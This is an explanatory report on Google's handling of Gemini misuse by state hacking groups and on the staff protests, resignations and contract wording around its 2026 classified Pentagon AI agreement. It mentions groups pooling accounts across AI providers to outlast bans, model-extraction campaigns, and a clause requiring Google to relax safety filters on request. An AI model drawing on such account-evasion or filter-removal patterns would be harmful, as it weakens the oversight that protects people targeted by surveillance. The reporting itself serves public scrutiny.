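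Google's Prohibited Use Policy sets the rules for users of its generative AI products. Google cited the policy at the end of each report from January 2025 to May 2026, but it did not quote the policy or say which rule APT42 or Temp.HEX had broken. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Google closed APT42's accounts because the tool would have tracked people or because the group works for Iran. Only the first reason would apply to users who built such a tool without working for a hostile state. Google also wrote in these reports that its AI Principles guide the design of its systems, and it used the same sentence before and after it removed the surveillance pledge from those principles.

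### What outsiders can check

In the four reports up to May 2026, Google did not say how many accounts it had disabled or how long state groups had used Gemini before it stopped them. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week throughout its attacks, which suggests that Google took some time to detect the group or close its accounts. A security team could reasonably leave an account open to watch for revealing mistakes, though the attackers' targets would be at risk in the meantime. An Iranian group gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used the mistake to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

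Google has disclosed more about attempts to copy its models than about state-backed misuse. In February 2026 it reported that one campaign to reproduce Gemini's reasoning had used more than 100,000 prompts and that its systems had recognised the attack in real time. By September it was reporting campaigns of more than 100 million prompts, according to Mitchell. These campaigns threaten Google's intellectual property. Comparable figures for state groups would help outsiders judge how well Google protects the people those groups target.

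It is also unclear how long the bans last. Google reported disabling APT42's accounts in November 2025 and reported disabling the group's assets again in February 2026. This does not prove that the group came back, because the February report covers the last three months of 2025 and the two reports may describe some of the same activity. More troubling evidence came in May 2026, when GTIG described a cluster with "notable overlaps" with Temp.HEX. The cluster was using tools that pool accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and closing one account does little to hinder a group with a steady supply of them.

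Google's strongest claim is that it has improved its models to refuse such requests. It made this claim about APT42's tool, among others, but published no test of it. Google could run the recorded requests through each new model and publish the share it refuses, without revealing the requests. An outside evaluator could check the result confidentially.

Even with a good result, surveillance requests would be hard to tell from ordinary ones, because a request to match phone numbers with names looks the same whether it comes from a delivery company or an intelligence service. Google acknowledged the general problem in November 2025, when it noted that some requests from hackers would have been harmless coming from a genuine competitor in a security contest. A model that refused every such request would be of little use to honest customers, so Google has to rely heavily on knowing who is asking.

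Google has good security reasons to withhold some of the detail. If it explained how it recognises a group, the group could change its habits. Others could learn from published prompts, and a description of a dissident's case might identify the dissident. Even from a count of the accounts closed for one group, its members could work out whether Google had missed any. These reasons are much weaker for a yearly total across all groups, or for how long Google typically takes to detect misuse.

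Some misuse of AI happens where Google cannot see it. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes a China-linked group that ran an open-source model inside its victims' own cloud systems, which leaves less of a trail than using a commercial service. The group did not need an account with an AI company, so no company could have stopped it by closing one.

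### Which governments the method can catch

The surveillance cases that Google has attributed to a country all involve Iran, China or Russia. In February and May 2026, it also named Saudi Arabia, an American partner, but for political satire and propaganda. In its first report, Google said it had found hacking groups from at least 17 other countries using Gemini, but it has not named those countries. It may have named Iran and China partly because they accounted for the most use. But Google did not say how much misuse leads it to name a country, so governments it has not named may also have misused Gemini.

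Anthropic (2026) reported in September that commercial spyware vendors were among those misusing its Claude models, and its cases included surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Google arranges its cases mainly by the stages of a cyberattack, so surveillance without hacking, whether by a government or a vendor, has no obvious place in that structure.

GTIG can act without knowing which state a group serves, as it did against the unattributed phishing group, but it needs some sign of hostile activity, such as an attack or a known server. A police force that buys Gemini through Google Cloud and searches records it already holds may give no such sign, even if it builds the same tool as APT42. Google might still discover the tool through other checks on its customers, but none of the surveillance cases involves a government that Google describes as a customer.

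GTIG's method also requires access to the prompts. Google may lack that access when a government runs its own workloads in the cloud, as Google's managers foresaw with Project Nimbus.

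## Government contracts and staff protest after the revision

Google's threat reports cover users it regards as hostile, whereas the US government is a customer. By 2026, Google's products were reaching US immigration authorities and classified US military networks.

### Immigration enforcement

The fullest account of the immigration work comes from a critic, Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Alex Turner was a research scientist at the laboratory until he resigned over the Pentagon contract. He describes four links between Google and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agencies include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE):

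- The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses names Google among the suppliers of generative AI that "improve the operational efficiency" of DHS.
- ICE gets Google Cloud services through other firms, such as ITC Federal.
- In October 2025 Google removed apps that warned people of ICE activity.
- Google gave ICE data from a student protester's account without first telling the student, which Turner says broke its terms of service.

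Only the student's case involves information about an identifiable person, but the surveillance pledge never covered disclosing data Google already held. "Operational efficiency" could mean drafting emails or sorting through case files. Turner does not show that immigration officers used Gemini or Google Cloud to watch anyone.

According to him, Google replied that the officers merely use commercially available cloud services. He objects to Google supplying ICE with any service, custom or standard. Google's reply is consistent with the distinction it drew between the two in 2025, but an agency can use either kind to search surveillance records.

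Turner says Google had already ignored a large petition on the issue, though he does not say how many people signed it. In February 2026, the month after federal officers shot two people dead, he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. He asked them to stop supplying ICE, and DHS more broadly, including through intermediaries, but none of them answered.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

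The Pentagon was already using Gemini for unclassified work. On 28 April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to extend this use to classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet. The military uses these networks for mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal and walked away*. A representative of Google's public-sector business confirmed the arrangement. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for such networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

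The contract is not public, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that its full details are classified. The Information reported these terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree on two things that the AI is "not intended for, and should not be used for". The sentence names "domestic mass surveillance" first and autonomous weapons second, and it ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control".
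- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The Next Web's early article *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that the agreement lacked carve-outs for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but warned that its information came from one anonymous source. A later article on the site quoted the contract's sentence on surveillance and weapons, which showed that the first article was wrong about the text, though the contract may still not limit these uses in practice. Turner quotes the same sentence but describes the deal as one without restrictions because he considers the sentence non-binding.

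### The surveillance sentence, word by word

Suppose a military intelligence office buys the phone-location records of a million Americans from a data broker and asks Gemini to list everyone who attended three or more protests.

Legal experts told Nolan that current US law lets the authorities buy commercial data and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. If the office's lawyers agree, the general permission for lawful uses covers this work. That permission already excludes illegal surveillance, so the separate sentence on surveillance can add something only where surveillance is lawful but objectionable, and Google has no veto in those cases.

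A contract that forbids something normally uses "shall not" or "may not". "Should not" reads as advice, and "not intended for" describes the product rather than the customer's duties. Experts told Nolan that the wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It might still be of some use, because if an official ignored it, Google could raise that breach of a written understanding when the contract came up for renewal.

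The word "domestic" fits the office's list, which concerns Americans at home. The sentence would not apply if the phones belonged to people in Mexico City. The 2018 pledge had no such limit because it relied on international norms that protect people of any nationality. It is also unclear from the reported text whether "domestic" depends on citizenship or location, which would determine whether it covers a foreign student in Boston or an American in Berlin.

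If the office runs a million records through Gemini and gets perhaps 200 names, it could call that a targeted search rather than "mass surveillance." It could also argue that the broker did the surveillance and Gemini only analysed the results. Turner calls this analysis profiling and fears it more than collection; the 2018 pledge covered both. Tracking a single dissident would probably not count as "mass" surveillance.

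The condition "without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply only to weapons, or to surveillance as well. On the broader reading, domestic mass surveillance is acceptable if people supervise it properly, though the reported text does not define "appropriate". Oversight makes sense for a weapon because a person can stop a mistaken strike. An analyst who checks each name on the protest list may catch errors, but the people correctly listed remain under surveillance.

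### What Google could see or stop

Google cannot see the military's queries to Gemini on an isolated network, Gemini's answers or the decisions officials make as a result, according to The Next Web. In a statement reported by PYMNTS, Google describes the arrangement as API access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure". Turner finds this description misleading. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own computing cluster, with no connection back to the company. If so, Google would not have the prompts it uses to identify hostile hackers and could not easily cut off a user.

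Google could build refusals into the model beforehand, but the agreement weakens that protection too. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms under its own Pentagon contract, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

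Some checks are possible despite secrecy. Before Google signed, Turner drafted a 25-page framework that would have barred customers from using Google's AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people not already under investigation. If a customer demanded "all lawful use", Google would have required the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses were lawful. For weapons, he proposed a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides, and an auditor with security clearance could presumably examine surveillance in the same way. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, but he thinks Google could then have walked away.

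### Who should set the limits

A Google spokesperson responded that the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight, Axios reported. The statement has the same ambiguity as the contract. It also does not explain why, if the Pentagon shares this consensus, the contract does not prohibit these uses. One possible reason is that officials object to a supplier policing them, regardless of how they intend to use the product.

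That objection has a reasonable argument behind it. Voters can remove a government and courts can stop it from breaking the law, but nobody elected Google's executives. A company that could veto military decisions during an operation would hold considerable public power. On this view, people who consider the purchase of location data an abuse should ask Congress to ban it.

The argument is stronger against a veto over individual operations than against terms agreed in advance. A company that declines to sell a product for one purpose leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or pass a law. The argument also depends on Congress and the courts, which may not act. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, and courts have difficulty reviewing programmes when the people affected do not know about them. Google could accept that lawmakers should decide and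 still lobby them for stricter rules.

### The staff letter and the drone contest

On 27 April, the day before the news of the agreement, hundreds of employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. The signatories argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only if it refused all classified work, because such uses might otherwise occur without staff knowing. They also wanted Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026).

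The number of signatories rose from about 560 to more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents. A DeepMind researcher later told Nolan that it had reached roughly 1,000. About a third of the early signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) quotes an organiser who claimed "almost total consensus" against the programme inside DeepMind, but the signatures alone cannot establish that.

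*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to staff on 28 April. Nolan reports that a memo told employees Google "proudly" works with the military and plans to continue. The DeepMind researcher complained that the company's internal memo on military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement, and that many colleagues had never heard of it.

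Google had turned down other military work that year. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, despite having advanced in the competition. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records linking the decision to an internal ethics review. This suggests that Google's review process can still stop a project when the intended use is clear from the start. With a general-purpose model on a classified network, the reviewers do not know what uses they are approving. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms then.

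### Resignations and the move of the responsibility team

DeepMind employees in Britain voted to unionise over military contracts in early May, according to Fortune's *DeepMind* page. Later that month, Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) announced that an engineer was bringing a legal claim for unlawful dismissal. He had helped to organise a petition to restore the ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. Google disputes his account and had concluded that he resigned, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

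In June, René Mayrhofer, a Google director, announced that he was leaving. The headline of Collins (2026), *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*, comes from his criticism of the company's leaders. Business Today (2026) reported that Mayrhofer, a pacifist, said nobody was debating or communicating the Pentagon deal within Google. He objected to offensive warfare, not specifically to surveillance.

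Turner published his essay in July. He had gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. Senior managers assured him through March that Google would not sign such a deal. In April he sent his framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment. In the essay, he paraphrases private conversations and tells readers to discount what they cannot verify.

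Turner also criticises Hassabis for insisting that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner quotes the remark after describing the April 2026 deal, but Hassabis made it a year earlier, while defending the February 2025 revision in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. He said the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights. The 2018 text did include that test, but it also included the exclusions, which Google dropped in the revision that Hassabis helped to announce.

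In late August news emerged that Google was moving its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs. The move brought the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models. Closer contact with senior executives could also give the team more influence. But the president of global affairs had defended the Pentagon contract, so staff had some reason to worry about how freely the team could challenge a future one.

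Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon uses its AI and to have no power to veto those uses. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles and acceptable use policy. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report, gives the same main contract terms as in April. Neither Kirsch nor Google mentioned any revision.

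The other was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after news of the classified deal. In an interview with openDemocracy on 6 November, she described a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), an executive had told British staff that week that the company would not enforce this clause against former employees who criticised it. The concession matters for surveillance because former staff are among the few people who can tell outsiders how Google reviews its contracts, though it does not free them to reveal classified information.

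### Why protest achieved less than in 2018

Google wrote its surveillance pledge in response to the Maven protest, so the protesters succeeded without a pledge to cite. Its deletion therefore cannot by itself explain why the 2026 protest failed. One difference was that staff in 2018 opposed a contract already running, and Google could satisfy them by letting it expire. In 2026 they were trying to stop a secret negotiation, and news of the agreement came a day after their letter.

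Staff were also in a weaker position. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had reduced workers' leverage, and that companies now thought AI might replace engineers. She added that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Far fewer people signed the 2026 letter than the roughly 4,000 who signed in 2018.

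Refusing had also become riskier for Google. Several competitors had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon had other suppliers. When Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Turner believes Google feared similar retaliation, pointing to its government contracts and its exposure to monopoly cases. No Google executive has publicly given that as the reason for signing.

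In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported, in an article that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven under pressure from an earlier staff protest. They worried that it might sign a contract and then back out again.
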